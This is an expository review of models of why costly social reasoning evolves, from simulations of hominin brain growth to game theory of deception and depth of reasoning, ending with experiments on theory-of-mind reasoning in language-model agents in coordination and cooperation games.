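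When the whole population formed a single group, tricks led to larger brains but hunting skills did not, because the population was already catching all the food available. When groups split at 15 members and competed for food, hunting skills produced larger brains than tricks did in any condition. Tricks now produced less brain growth, because they only redistribute food within a group, while larger brains make children take more resources to raise. Groups with smaller brains could therefore grow faster. When individuals could learn both kinds of skill, brains expanded at every level of competition between groups.

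The advantage of hunting skills also depends on how often individuals change groups. In the main simulations, only 2–3% of individuals did so in their lifetime. More migration made tricks more effective and hindered the development of hunting skills, presumably because migrants carry skills between groups and make the groups more alike.

Gavrilets modelled inherited ability instead of learned skills and reached a similar conclusion about competition between groups. Collaborative ability, α, determines how well group members combine their efforts. If each of *n* members makes effort *x*, the group's effective effort is *n*^α·*x*. Eight members who each contribute 1 unit have an effective effort of 2.8 units when α is 0.5, 8 when it is 1, and 22.6 when it is 1.5.

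In one version of the model, groups work against nature, for example by hunting or driving off predators. Greater collaborative ability spreads only if individuals already contribute a good deal, because coordinating people better achieves little if they do almost nothing. In the other version, groups compete with one another for resources. Even a small effort helps a group if it exceeds its neighbours' effort, so collaborative ability evolves under a much wider range of conditions. Gavrilets infers that people collaborated in conflicts between groups first and only later in hunting large game. This order is easier to produce in the model, but the model contains no archaeological evidence that it occurred.

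Ability can still fail to evolve if it reduces fitness too much. Each unit of α above its baseline reduces an individual's fitness by a proportion *s*, and in conflicts between groups the ability spreads only if *s* is below about ln(*n*)/(*n* − 1). This limit is 0.46 for groups of 4, 0.30 for groups of 8 and 0.23 for groups of 12. The ability evolves less easily in larger groups because a group's performance depends on its members' average ability. In a group of 12, an individual who improves raises that average by only a twelfth of the improvement but bears the whole loss of fitness. The original social brain hypothesis predicts the opposite, that larger groups favour larger brains.

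Gavrilets found that realistically low relatedness made little difference to these results. This is compatible with McNally and colleagues' suggestion, which concerns relatedness high enough to make unconditional help worthwhile.

### Brains that have to earn their energy

González-Forero and Gardner's 2018 model links brain size to the energy a female obtains and uses as she grows. She divides this energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Part of the brain's energy goes to learning and remembering skills, which help her obtain more food. The model uses physiological measurements of the energy needed to maintain brain tissue, which comes to about 270 kcal a day for a 1.3 kg brain.

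The female meets four kinds of challenge. She may have to get food alone, get it with a partner, outwit another individual for it, or join a partner in outwitting another pair. The model came closest to modern human brain and body sizes when 60% of the challenges were ecological and faced alone, 30% were cooperative, and 10% were competition between groups.

In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) describe these percentages as shares of the challenges, not shares of the brain's expansion. Cooperative challenges made brains smaller in the model because an individual could rely on a partner's skills instead of growing a larger brain to acquire her own. The best fit for Neanderthals, who had larger brains, had 80% ecological challenges and 20% cooperative ones. Three of the four shares were free to vary (the fourth makes up the total), and the researchers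 chose them to match only two numbers, adult brain size and adult body size. A close match is therefore weak evidence that our ancestors faced challenges in those proportions.

Simulated brains reached human size when a larger share of challenges were ecological and learning continued to bring in substantially more food even for skilled individuals. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that accumulated culture could sustain these gains from learning by giving skilled people more to learn, though the model does not represent culture directly.

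Competition between individuals started arms races in brain size, but these did not lead to stable human-sized brains. This is probably because when both rivals become more skilled, neither gets more food from the other, yet both need more food to maintain their larger brains. In the model by Gavrilets and Vose, a winner gains mates, and the reduction in survival is small compared with that gain.

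The 2018 result counts against social competition for food as the cause of human-sized brains, given these energy requirements, but it does not rule out every social explanation. Females in the model reproduce by cloning, so no one competes for mates. Survival is constant, so the model leaves out protection from predators, the main benefit of staying together in Dunbar and Shultz's bonding version.

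### A by-product of selection for fertility

In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) ran the same model over evolutionary time and concluded that the brain expanded without direct selection for brain size. Fertility in the model depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. Genes that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles later in life, so selection for more follicles enlarges the brain too.

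The brain is still useful in the model because it stores the skills that bring in food, and that food helps to produce the follicles. The model's assumptions rule out direct selection on brain size, since survival is constant and fertility is proportional to follicle number. The additional offspring that a female gains through better foraging still count as a benefit of her larger brain in the condition *B*′(*m*) > *C*′(*m*).

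Larger brains raised fitness overall early in the simulated expansion, but surprisingly, the final brain was slightly larger than was best for fitness. Genes controlled how the body allocated energy during growth and could not change brain size alone, so smaller brains did not evolve. When the ancestors had small bodies, brains could shrink drastically under the same conditions that otherwise produced human-sized ones.

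### Brains for storing knowledge

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) attributes brain expansion to learning. According to Markov and Markov, individuals in that model acquire useful knowledge on their own or from others. This knowledge improves their survival and reproduction, and can also increase the number of individuals the environment supports. Groups do not compete for limited food, and the knowledge has no particular content, so it need not concern other individuals.

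Runaway growth in this model requires ancestors that are already fairly clever and an environment rich enough to reward what they learn. It is also more likely if learners can pick out knowledgeable individuals to copy, which is a modest form of modelling others because a learner has to judge who knows more. Group size also evolves in the model, so if larger groups contain more knowledge, brain size and group size could rise together even though no one gains by outwitting a companion.

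Markov and Markov argue that the model by Gavrilets and Vose works in the same way. Its males learn tricks for winning mates, but any useful skill that was hard to learn and passed on by copying would start the same feedback. If this argument is right, the explosive phase supports the cultural explanation as much as the Machiavellian one.

### How the cost enters

| Model | What greater ability costs | What it can win |
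|---|---|---|
| Gavrilets and Vose | Survival to adulthood, by at most 22% | Mates |
| McNally and colleagues | Part of the payoff, according to the number of neurons | Better outcomes with each partner |
| Gavrilets | A proportion of fitness | Resources for the group |
| Markov and Markov | Food needed for each child | Food for oneself or the group |
| González-Forero | Energy to grow and run tissue | Energy from food |

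All five models penalize individuals for having the ability to model others, but none adds a penalty for each prediction. This is reasonable for energy, since running a larger brain uses much more of it than an hour of hard thought. But simulated individuals never lose feeding time to thinking about rivals, so the models may underestimate the disadvantages of social reasoning.

Gavrilets and Vose tie the added risk of death to the fraction of the capacity ceiling that an individual has reached. A capacity of 16 under a ceiling of 16 therefore carries the same risk as a capacity of 64 under a ceiling of 64, and each stored tactic adds a quarter as much risk in the second case. This choice could help to explain their finding that raising the ceiling led to greater final capacity. The model does not link its 12% risk of death at full capacity to the energy that a real brain uses.

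The results of Markov and Markov depend on which abilities require a lot of brain tissue. Brains ended up smaller when a given amount of memory required either more or less tissue than in their main simulations. If it requires less, the same memory fits in a smaller brain. If it requires more, simple skills gain an advantage because they fit into small memories and spread quickly, and a population that relies on simple skills has less need for large memories. This feedback also made brains shrink late in many of their simulations.

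They then made accurate learning require brain volume too, with 30 units needed for perfect accuracy. Under strong competition between groups, accuracy still rose to about 0.9 when hunting skills were available, adding 27 units to a brain that had started at 20. This requirement does not favour simple skills, because it makes every skill equally hard to acquire. The final brains were much larger than before, but the individuals were about as skilled. Brain volume in this model is the sum of the volumes that different abilities require, so a larger brain may simply mean that the same ability requires more volume.

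### What a simulation can establish about history

Gavrilets and Vose say they aimed to test whether the Machiavellian argument is plausible and to find which factors matter most. They do not claim to explain why only the human lineage underwent such a large brain expansion. Their model requires little more than male rivalry, learned tactics and enough time, so if it were a complete account, we might expect other primates' brains to have expanded similarly.

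González-Forero and Gómez-Robles propose using simulations to infer how brain expansion actually happened. They would build several models that make numerical predictions of brain and body sizes, compare the predictions with fossils and with the growth of living people, and keep the models that fit best. Physicists and climate scientists use this approach for events they cannot repeat. So far, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles have compared only one model with the evidence, and without a formal statistical test.

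That model reproduces the adult brain and body sizes of six human species, as well as a long childhood and an adolescence. It reproduces the evolutionary path to those sizes less well. On the time scale used for illustration, *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its typical brain size within about 1.1 million years of the origin of the genus *Homo*, roughly a million years earlier than in the fossil record. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles. The model also has early human relatives getting most of their food cooperatively and later ones getting it mostly alone, which seems at odds with what researchers know about chimpanzees.

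Human brains have become somewhat smaller in recent prehistory, but this cannot show which explanation is right, because three of these models can produce a decline. In the model by Gavrilets and Vose, brains should shrink when winning contests brings fewer mates. In Markov and Markov's model, they shrink as simpler skills replace complicated ones. In González-Forero's model, the human brain loses about 20 g after its peak, although this happens some 180,000 years ago, much earlier than fossils suggest.

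Researchers could compare the social and ecological explanations more fairly by putting both into one model. For example, they could keep the measured energy requirements in González-Forero's model but let skilled individuals win mates, or let groups that stay together lose fewer members to predators. If human-sized brains then evolved with few ecological challenges, the 2018 result would be due more to the omission of these benefits than to the energy a brain needs.

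## Game theory of paying to predict an opponent

Simulations of brain expansion combine genetics, growth and learning, so it is often hard to tell which assumption produced a result. Game theorists leave out most of these processes. They compare individuals that give up some of their payoff to predict an opponent with individuals that do not, and work out which kind spreads.

### Readers, blind cooperators and defectors

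The following example uses invented numbers. Helping costs 1 and gives the partner 3, as in earlier examples. Individuals from a large population meet in random pairs, and each decides once whether to help. Blind cooperators help everyone, and defectors help no one. Readers pay *k* = 0.1 in every meeting to identify the partner's type, then help unless the partner is a defector. *k* can include both the cost per use and the capacity cost divided by the number of meetings in a lifetime.

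| Payoff to | Meeting a blind cooperator | Meeting a defector | Meeting a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind cooperator | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader | 1.9 | −0.1 | 1.9 |

Let *b*, *d* and *r* be the shares of blind cooperators, defectors and readers. Their average payoffs are 2 − 3*d*, 3*b* and 1.9 − 2*d*. Readers do better than blind cooperators only when *d* is above 0.1, because reading avoids a loss of 1 when the partner is a defector but lowers the payoff by 0.1 in every encounter. If readers recognised only half the defectors they met, the threshold would rise to 0.2.

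Defectors do better than blind cooperators when readers make up less than a third of the population, because a defector saves 1 in every meeting by not helping but misses out on 3 whenever it meets a reader. All three types earn the same (1.7 per meeting) when the population contains 10% defectors, about 57% blind cooperators and about 33% readers. This share of readers does not depend on *k*, the payoff a reader gives up to read its opponent. If *k* doubled to 0.2, the three types would earn the same with about 33% readers, 20% defectors and about 47% blind cooperators.

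To find out whether a population would stay at this point, we need a rule for how the shares change. Replicator dynamics is the standard one. Each type's share *x* grows or shrinks according to how far its payoff *f* is above or below the population average *f̄*:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*).

Any small disturbance from the rest point grows. Suppose the share of defectors rises slightly above 10%. Readers then gain on blind cooperators, and once readers exceed a third of the population, defectors decline. When defectors fall below 10%, blind cooperators gain on readers, and when readers become scarce, defectors increase again. Each surge of defectors also displaces some readers, which makes defecting more profitable. Near the rest point, each swing is about 2.4 times as wide as the one before.

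Eventually defectors displace nearly all the blind cooperators while readers are too rare to recover, and only defectors remain. A rare reader cannot invade this population, because defectors earn 0 from one another while the reader finds no one to cooperate with and loses 0.1 in every meeting. Readers could spread only if more than 5% of their meetings were with other readers, either because they made up more than 5% of the population or because they lived close enough together. Conditional cooperation broke down in a similar way in the neural-network simulations.

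### Why different depths of reasoning can coexist

The best depth of reasoning also depends on what the other players do. Suppose a level-0 player in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock. A level-1 player expects rock and plays paper, a level-2 player expects paper and plays scissors, and a level-3 player expects scissors and plays rock. The level-3 player makes the same move as the level-0 player after three more steps of thought, so it does worse if those steps use any time or energy.

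Dale Stahl published a more general version of this result in 1993, according to Robalino and Robson's *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (2014). In Stahl's model, smarter players rule out strategies that less smart players would never use. Players who do not reason at all but happen to have the right strategy can survive alongside the smarter ones in a wide range of circumstances. In 2012, Erik Mohlin extended this kind of analysis to players who face several games, learn from experience and have some information about their opponents' types. Less sophisticated players still coexisted with more sophisticated ones in the long run.

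Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, show how several levels can coexist when each level costs more than the one below. In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a player with a higher cognitive level always tricks a lower-level opponent into a losing move. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and players of the same level average 0 against each other. Suppose level 1 is free and each further level costs another 0.8, so that level 2 costs 0.8 and level 3 costs 1.6. The three levels earn the same if 20% of players are at level 1, 60% at level 2 and 20% at level 3:

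- Level 1 loses to the other 80% of players and gets −0.8.
- Level 2 wins as often as it loses and pays 0.8, so it also gets −0.8.
- Level 3 beats 80% of players and pays 1.6, which again leaves −0.8.

A level-4 player would beat everyone here, but its net payoff would be only 1 − 2.4 = −1.4. Everyone would be better off if the population stayed at level 1, where the average payoff is 0, but a single level-2 player would then earn 0.2 and level 2 would spread. This game is a simple model of the competitive version of the social intelligence hypothesis.

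### When new games keep arriving

In Stahl's model, a player can do well by happening to have the right strategy. Robalino and Robson argue that such luck cannot last if players keep meeting new games. They compare naive players, who learn each game separately, with players who learn what their opponents want and apply that knowledge to new games.

In the simplest version, a first player goes left or right, and a second player then chooses between two outcomes. Suppose going left leads to an outcome worth either 10 or 1 to the first player, and going right leads to one worth either 6 or 4. Left is the better choice only if the second player prefers the outcome that gives the first player 10. A first player who is new to this game and knows nothing about the second player's preferences will choose wrongly half the time. One who has seen second players choose between the same two left-hand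 outcomes in another game can predict which of them will follow a move to the left.

The full model has any number of stages, with *A* possible actions at each decision. A large population plays each role, and everyone in a role has the same preferences. Players know how much they value each outcome but not how much others value it. Each game's outcomes are drawn at random from a pool, and new outcomes enter the pool one at a time. When the pool contains *S* outcomes, players play about *S*^α games before the next outcome arrives, so a higher α means that new outcomes arrive more slowly.

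Robalino and Robson prove that if

1 < α < *A*² − 1,

one strategy eventually takes over in every role except that of the last player, who needs no predictions. Players with this strategy learn the preferences of everyone who moves after them. They then make the best choice on the assumption that those players will do the same, which game theorists call playing a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The proof works because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than possible games. With two stages and two actions at each, α must lie between 1 and 3. If α is 2, the population has played about 328,000 games by the time the pool has grown from 1 outcome to 100. Those 100 outcomes form only 4,950 pairs, so players have had many chances to see which outcome in each pair an opponent prefers. But the same 100 outcomes can be arranged into 100 million games, so nearly every game is still new. Naive players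 never catch up, however well they play games they have met before.

In games with more than two stages, players learn each other's preferences starting with those of the last players. The last players always pick the outcome they prefer, so their choices reveal what they want. Once the players before them know what the last players want, their choices reveal their preferences too, and so on back to the first player.

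The result still holds if learning others' preferences has a small cost in every game. Robalino and Robson do not say how small, but we can calculate it for their two-stage example, in which payoffs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 2. A naive first player in a new game does best by choosing the side with the higher average payoff. This player picks the worse side in a quarter of new games and earns about 1.62 on average, while a player who knows the second player's preferences earns about 1.67. Learning preferences is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.05 per game.

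The theorem also suggests that modelling others may need less memory than not modelling them. A naive player has to remember what happened in each game, whereas a player who learns preferences has to remember only choices between pairs of outcomes. In longer games, naive players in the early roles face even more combinations, but learning preferences still requires only that α exceed 1.

Modelling others has a clear advantage only at intermediate rates of novelty, when α is between 1 and *A*² − 1. If α is below 1, new outcomes arrive too fast for anyone to learn preferences, and naive players may do better because they avoid the extra burden of modelling others. If α is above *A*² − 1, naive players may again do better, because those in at least one role have already met most of their games.

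The players in this model don't need theory of mind in the sense of attributing beliefs. Robalino and Robson call the ability a "theory of preferences" and say that only the players' behaviour matters. The model also leaves out the need to learn about particular individuals, because everyone in the same role wants the same things. It leaves out deception too, because the populations are so large that one individual's choices don't affect what others learn, and so no one can gain by hiding its preferences. An animal in a small group may well gain by misleading its companions.

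People seem to learn in roughly this way. In an experiment by Robalino, Robson and Erik Kimbrough, participants playing two-stage games became better at predicting their opponents' preferences, but the researchers found no similar evidence that participants learned complete games.

### Tournaments with changing payoffs

Qi and Vul object in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* (2020) that Robalino and Robson's players must learn about each new outcome separately, so they cannot adapt immediately to a completely new game. Qi and Vul instead simulated players who learn a single number about an opponent, λ, which is how much the opponent values others' payoffs compared with its own. λ is 0 for a selfish opponent, positive for an altruistic one, and negative for a spiteful one. A player that has estimated λ can predict the opponent's choices in any game, provided the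 opponent's goals take this form.

Their tournament included selfish, altruistic and spiteful players. Some of each kind estimated the opponent's λ from its past choices, while others assumed that it would choose at random. A seventh type, tit-for-tat, copied its opponent's last move. Every pair played 100 rounds, with different payoffs each time. Qi and Vul then used the average scores to simulate evolution from equal numbers of all seven types.

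| Games in the tournament | Types left at the end |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with changing payoffs | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| Symmetric games, in which both players face the same choices and payoffs | About 70% selfish players who did not predict, 30% selfish players who did |
| All games with two players and two actions each | Mostly selfish players who predicted |

Predicting made almost no difference to selfish players in the prisoner's dilemmas, because defecting gave them more whatever the opponent did. In symmetric games, predicting helped them against opponents who did not predict but hurt them against tit-for-tat and against players who also predicted. Players who predicted assumed that their opponents were not predicting them, so they misjudged those who were. Predicting had a general advantage only in the most varied set of games.

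Qi and Vul did not deduct anything from players' payoffs for predicting. Their results therefore show where prediction is useful, but not how large a deduction would cancel its benefit. They also started the evolutionary simulations only from equal numbers, and they acknowledge that other starting points could matter.

### The effective cost of deception

The readers in the opening example follow a rule of helping anyone who is not a defector. A selfish reader that identified a blind cooperator would refuse to help and get 3 instead of 2, before any deduction for the reading, so it is not obvious why readers would keep to the rule. Heller and Mohlin offer one possible reason. Others can see what a player wants, and may refuse to cooperate with one that prefers to exploit them.

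In their model, individuals inherit preferences and a cognitive level. They act on their preferences, but their evolutionary success depends on their real payoffs minus the cost of their cognitive level. When two players of the same level meet, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium, in which neither would prefer the result of changing only its own move. A player with a higher level has some probability of deceiving a lower-level opponent. If it succeeds, it sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do.

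Heller and Mohlin call an outcome efficient if it gives the two players the largest total payoff, before subtracting the cost of cognition. They call a population stable if no small group of newcomers can do better than its existing members. Their main result covers games in which different combinations of actions give different payoffs and totals, and in which a player has some way to keep its opponent below the efficient payoff. In these games only efficient outcomes can be stable, and an efficient outcome is stable if and only if

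*g* ≤ *c*, where *c* = min *k*ₙ/*q*ₙ.

Here *g* is the most a player could gain by departing from the efficient outcome while its partner keeps to it. The cost of cognitive level *n* is *k*ₙ, and *q*ₙ is the probability that a player at that level deceives a player at the lowest level, which has zero cost. The effective cost of deception, *c*, is the smallest value of *k*ₙ/*q*ₙ among the higher levels.

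In the helping game, a player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2, so *g* is 1. Suppose there is one affordable higher level, which costs 0.3. If a player at that level deceives cooperators 20% of the time, it gains an average of 0.2 per meeting. The effective cost of deception is then 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so cooperation is stable. If deception succeeds half the time, the effective cost falls to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and cooperation is unstable.

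When cooperation is stable, everyone has the lowest cognitive level, because a higher level would lower their payoff now that deception no longer brings a gain. When cooperation is unstable, these games have no stable population. Heller and Mohlin suggest that populations may then cycle between naive cooperation and mixtures of different cognitive levels. In this class of games, a Machiavellian arms race can therefore occur only while the population is out of equilibrium.

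They also consider players whose preferences depend on their opponent's type. A whole population of such players can settle at a higher cognitive level, because its members can punish anyone who saves energy by dropping to a lower one. Individuals may therefore keep an ability that uses energy mainly because others would treat them worse if they lost it.

The result for the helping game depends on players of equal level always seeing each other's preferences. When Heller and Mohlin let this sometimes fail, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was never stable, however costly deception was. Few animals can read one another so reliably, so the condition *g* ≤ *c* describes how cost and success trade off better than it predicts when real animals will cooperate.

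### Optimists in the centipede game

Reasoning further ahead can be a disadvantage even when it takes no extra effort. Researchers have studied this with the centipede game, in which two players alternately choose whether to pass or to take the larger share of a pot and end the game. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass.

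Suppose there are six turns, the pot doubles with each pass, and whoever takes gets four fifths of it. On the last turn the pot is 16, so the second player gets 12.8 by taking. Passing would double the pot to 32 but leave the second player with only a fifth of it, or 6.4. The first player, foreseeing this, should take one turn earlier, which gives the second player a reason to take before that. If both reason all the way back, the first player takes 0.4 on the first turn and leaves the other with 0.1. If neither reasoned this way, they would reach the last turn, where the second player would get 12.8 and the first 3.2.

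According to Saponara and colleagues, an earlier model by Tom Lenaerts and colleagues (2024) found that intermediate depths of reasoning evolved together with optimism about what others would do, but only when there was a prospect of larger rewards later in the game. Everyone in that model reasoned in the same way and made the same kind of mistakes, whereas Saponara and colleagues let different kinds of reasoning compete.

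Their players could take as early as possible, aim for their own highest payoff without considering the opponent, or reason to some depth with occasional mistakes at each step. The mistakes could be random, biased towards later turns (optimistic) or towards earlier ones (pessimistic). The researchers set the mistake rate to match data from two experiments with people. At the higher rate (0.19), optimists who reasoned one step ahead took over when differences in payoff strongly affected which strategies spread. At the lower rate (0.06), optimists made up more than 60% of the population, and two steps became the most common depth. Players who always took as early as possible died out.

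Deeper reasoning failed because each step added another chance of error and built on the errors before it. Optimism probably helped because the pot grows so quickly. With the payoffs above, a first player who takes on the third turn gets 1.6. Passing instead brings 0.8 if the other player takes on the fourth turn, and 6.4 if the other player passes and the first player takes on the fifth. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a pass is more than one in seven, so a player who is too optimistic about that chance will often still make the right choice.

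Optimists did not always take over completely. With the higher error rate and weaker selection, the population could settle at 60% optimists who reasoned one step ahead and 40% players who did not reason about the opponent. When errors were too frequent, any reasoning about the opponent was a disadvantage. In longer games, which had larger final pots, optimists could succeed over a wider range of error rates.

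These findings depend heavily on the game. Optimism is useful in this one because both players can gain by continuing. In the hiding game, the apes lost by treating an opponent as a friend. The researchers also chose the error rates to fit human data, so the agreement with human behaviour is less impressive than it looks.

### What a complicated strategy costs

A player that calculates its response to each opponent needs more cognition than one that always does the same thing. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton studied what evolves when this extra cognition reduces a player's fitness.

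In their main example, each player chooses how much effort *a* to make, and gets

*a*(κ*a*′ + *m* − *a*),

where *a*′ is the other player's effort. *m* is a constant, and κ determines whether one player's effort helps the other (above 0) or harms it (below 0). Some players have a fixed effort. Others, whom DiGiovanni and colleagues call rational, know what their opponent is like and calculate the best response according to their own preferences. These preferences can include some concern for the opponent's payoff, or some spite.

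With κ = 0.5 and *m* = 1, evolution in a population of only rational players favours those who value the other's payoff a third as much as their own. They choose an effort of 0.75 and get about 0.469 each, compared with 0.444 for selfish players. But a player who always chooses 0.75 gets the same payoff without calculating anything. If calculating lowers a player's payoff at all, these fixed-effort players replace the rational ones. Players who make slightly less effort replace them in turn, until everyone makes the fixed effort that selfish players would choose, about 0.67. Similarly, blind cooperators replace readers when defectors are rare, which lets defectors return.

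DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in a single game of this kind, any penalty for calculation leaves one fixed action as the only stable strategy. When individuals play several games, a fixed-action player has to learn a suitable action for each, while a rational player can use the same preferences in all of them. The researchers therefore added a penalty for each separate action or preference in a strategy. In simulations with two games, rational strategies won if this penalty was high enough and the games differed enough. A single fixed action still won when the games were almost identical or one was extremely rare.

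The cost of each separate action had to be large compared with the cost of calculation. In most of DiGiovanni and colleagues' simulations it was 100 or 200 times as large, which they admit might seem unrealistic. They cite an argument that the cost of developing a rational procedure matters only as a tiebreaker, while the costs of learning and recognising each situation are substantial. This seems doubtful for brains, because maintaining the tissue uses far more energy than an extra hour of thought. But the ratio should matter less for an individual that faces many games, because a rational player facing 100 games that each need a different action avoids learning 99 additional actions.

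Players who model each other successfully are not necessarily better off. When effort harms the other player, evolution among rational players favours spite, and both end up with less than two selfish players would get. In simulations where effort harmed the other player in 90% of games, a high penalty for each separate action produced rational populations with nearly the lowest total payoff.

### Where the models agree and conflict

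In all these models, a prediction is worth paying for only if it can lead to a better choice. Suppose it does so with probability *p*, and the better choice brings an extra *g* on average. Paying *k* is worthwhile if

*pg* > *k*.

When players who read their opponents are compared with blind cooperators, *p* is the share of defectors and *g* is 1. In Robalino and Robson's two-stage example, knowing the opponent's preferences corrects a quarter of choices and gains about 0.2 per correction, which gives the limit of 0.05. For Heller and Mohlin's deceivers, *p* is the chance that deception succeeds. A selfish player in a single prisoner's dilemma defects whatever it expects its opponent to do, so *p* is zero and even a prediction that takes little effort is wasted.

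The models differ on whether predicting others remains useful once it becomes common. Readers reduce the number of defectors, which removes the reason for reading, whereas new outcomes keep arriving however well players predict one another. This helps to explain why readers go through unstable cycles while players who learn preferences take over. An animal in a stable group with familiar problems may therefore have little continuing use for predictions that take effort, unless its companions keep changing their behaviour in response to its own.

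Researchers disagree more directly about whether inefficient behaviour can last. Heller and Mohlin argue that it cannot, because newcomers could behave like everyone else towards existing members but cooperate among themselves, which game theorists call a secret handshake. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that telling the two kinds of partner apart requires a more complicated strategy, and that this complexity lowers the newcomers' payoffs enough to stop them from spreading while they are rare. In the opening example, readers try this handshake among defectors. They would succeed if reading did not reduce their payoffs, but when it subtracts 0.1 they fail unless they begin with more than 5% of the population or meet one another often enough.

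The models also differ on whether deep reasoning evolves. In Robalino and Robson's theorem, players who reason correctly to the end of the game take over, whereas in the centipede model they die out. In Rand and Nowak's earlier model of the centipede game, strong selection also favoured taking as early as possible, but players followed fixed strategies without errors of reasoning. Saponara and colleagues attribute the difference to such errors. Even a modest error rate matters when each prediction depends on the one before. A chain of three predictions is right 73% of the time if each step is right 90% of the time, but only 22% of the time if each step is right 60% of the time.

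## Artificial agents and the limits of the comparison

An AI agent that negotiates a supply contract gains from predicting what the other side will accept, much as a monkey gains from predicting what a rival will do. Most recent experiments on such agents use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Many of these models can write out steps of reasoning before they answer, and every extra token takes computation. Researchers can therefore measure how much computation an agent uses to predict the other side's response, which is much harder to do for an animal, but they seldom compare that amount with the payoff.

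### Matching a partner's depth of reasoning

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested whether deeper reasoning about a partner helps two agents coordinate. In their simplest game, the agents simultaneously choose A or B in each of 15 rounds. Each agent gets 5 points when their choices differ and nothing when they match, for a maximum of 75 each. Every game starts from a round in which the choices matched, and each agent sees only its partner's last choice.

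All the agents ran on one model, Llama 3.3, and each reasoned to a fixed depth. A level-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and picks the opposite of the partner's last choice. A level-1 agent predicts what a level-0 partner would do and responds to that, and a level-2 agent does the same for a level-1 partner.

There was also an adaptive agent, which estimates its partner's level. It predicts what a partner at level 0, 1 or 2 would do and compares each prediction with what the partner does. One version always assumes the level that has predicted best so far. The other picks a level at random, with levels that have predicted better more likely to be chosen. The table gives average scores.

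| Agent | With level 0 | With level 1 | With level 2 | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive, best record | 75 | 70 | 75 | 0 |
| Adaptive, random pick | 73 | 70 | 73 | 68 |

Two level-0 agents keep matching because both switch after every failure. Two level-1 agents also keep matching, because each expects the other to switch and so stays put. A level-0 agent succeeds with a level-1 partner because the level-0 agent switches and the level-1 agent stays. Agents that chose by coin toss would average 37.5 points, so in this game reasoning at the wrong depth was much worse than choosing at random.

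Estimating the partner's level helps when partners vary. If a partner is equally likely to be at any of the three levels, a level-1 agent averages 50 points and the adaptive agent that follows the best record averages about 73. But the adaptive agent scores nothing with its own copy, because the two have identical records and make the same choice, and matching choices earn no points. The random version avoids this problem because chance eventually makes the two copies differ.

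Even the random-pick version would not take over a whole population. A level-0 agent scores 73 points when paired with a random-pick agent, while two random-pick agents score only 68 with each other. If these were the only two types and they multiplied according to their scores, the population would settle at about 6% level-0 agents. Frequency-dependent selection would therefore maintain a few simple agents whose partners adjust to them, even before any points are deducted for computation.

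Mu and colleagues do not report tokens or computing time, but their design allows a rough estimate. If each prediction and each final choice takes one run of the model, a level-1 agent needs two runs per turn. The adaptive agent needs up to seven, with six to predict what partners at the three levels would do and one to choose. Both agents earn 75 points with a level-0 partner.

Mismatched depths do harm partly because the game is so narrow. In a version with three options, two of the three succeed for any choice the partner makes, and choosing at random would earn 50 points. Mismatched pairs averaged between 40.5 and 66 points in that version. The researchers also made the model's answers more random there, so it is unclear which change helped.

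Adaptive agents had a smaller advantage in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. They needed an average of 48 or 49 steps across different partners, while agents with a fixed level needed 56 to 65. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour brings reward, also needed 49, although it has no separate step for predicting its partner. It had acquired its skill in training, so it did not have to work out its partner's level during play.

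### When a better prediction changes nothing

Predicting the other player is useful in coordination games because the right option depends on what that player chooses. In many other games, one choice is good against most opponents. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measured this in a language model that played repeated games against simple programs. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal state) estimated which opponent the model had identified.

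Against a program that played at random, the model identified its opponent correctly only 26% of the time, yet it made the best choice with a probability of 0.87. Constant defection is the safe response to an unpredictable opponent, so knowing the opponent would have changed little. In the condition *pg* > *k*, *p* was close to zero, so almost any effort put into prediction would have been wasted.

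Identification seemed to matter more against tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move. At the end of almost half of those rounds, the model had misidentified its opponent. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it learned to cooperate in return. But this is only a correlation. A history in which defection clearly brought retaliation could both reveal tit-for-tat and teach the model to cooperate, even if the identification had no effect on the choice.

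*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) comes closer to testing cause. Some of its opponents reason to a set depth, like the computer strategies in the primate hiding game. When the researchers gave a language model the simulated opponent's beliefs, the model made better predictions and choices. Asking models to report their own beliefs about the opponent, or to keep notes, did not consistently improve their predictions. The models therefore seem to have difficulty inferring the opponent's state from its past moves, and using extra tokens to describe that state may not help.

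Reasoning can also make agents less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether to contribute money to a pool shared by a group of four. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally. A player that contributes 1 gets back only 0.5 of it, but if all four contribute, each ends with 2. GPT-4o contributed less often when it reasoned step by step, and asking it to reflect on its decision reduced cooperation by 57.7%. This left the group worse off, but it was not an error by the player, because in a single round a player earns more by keeping the money.

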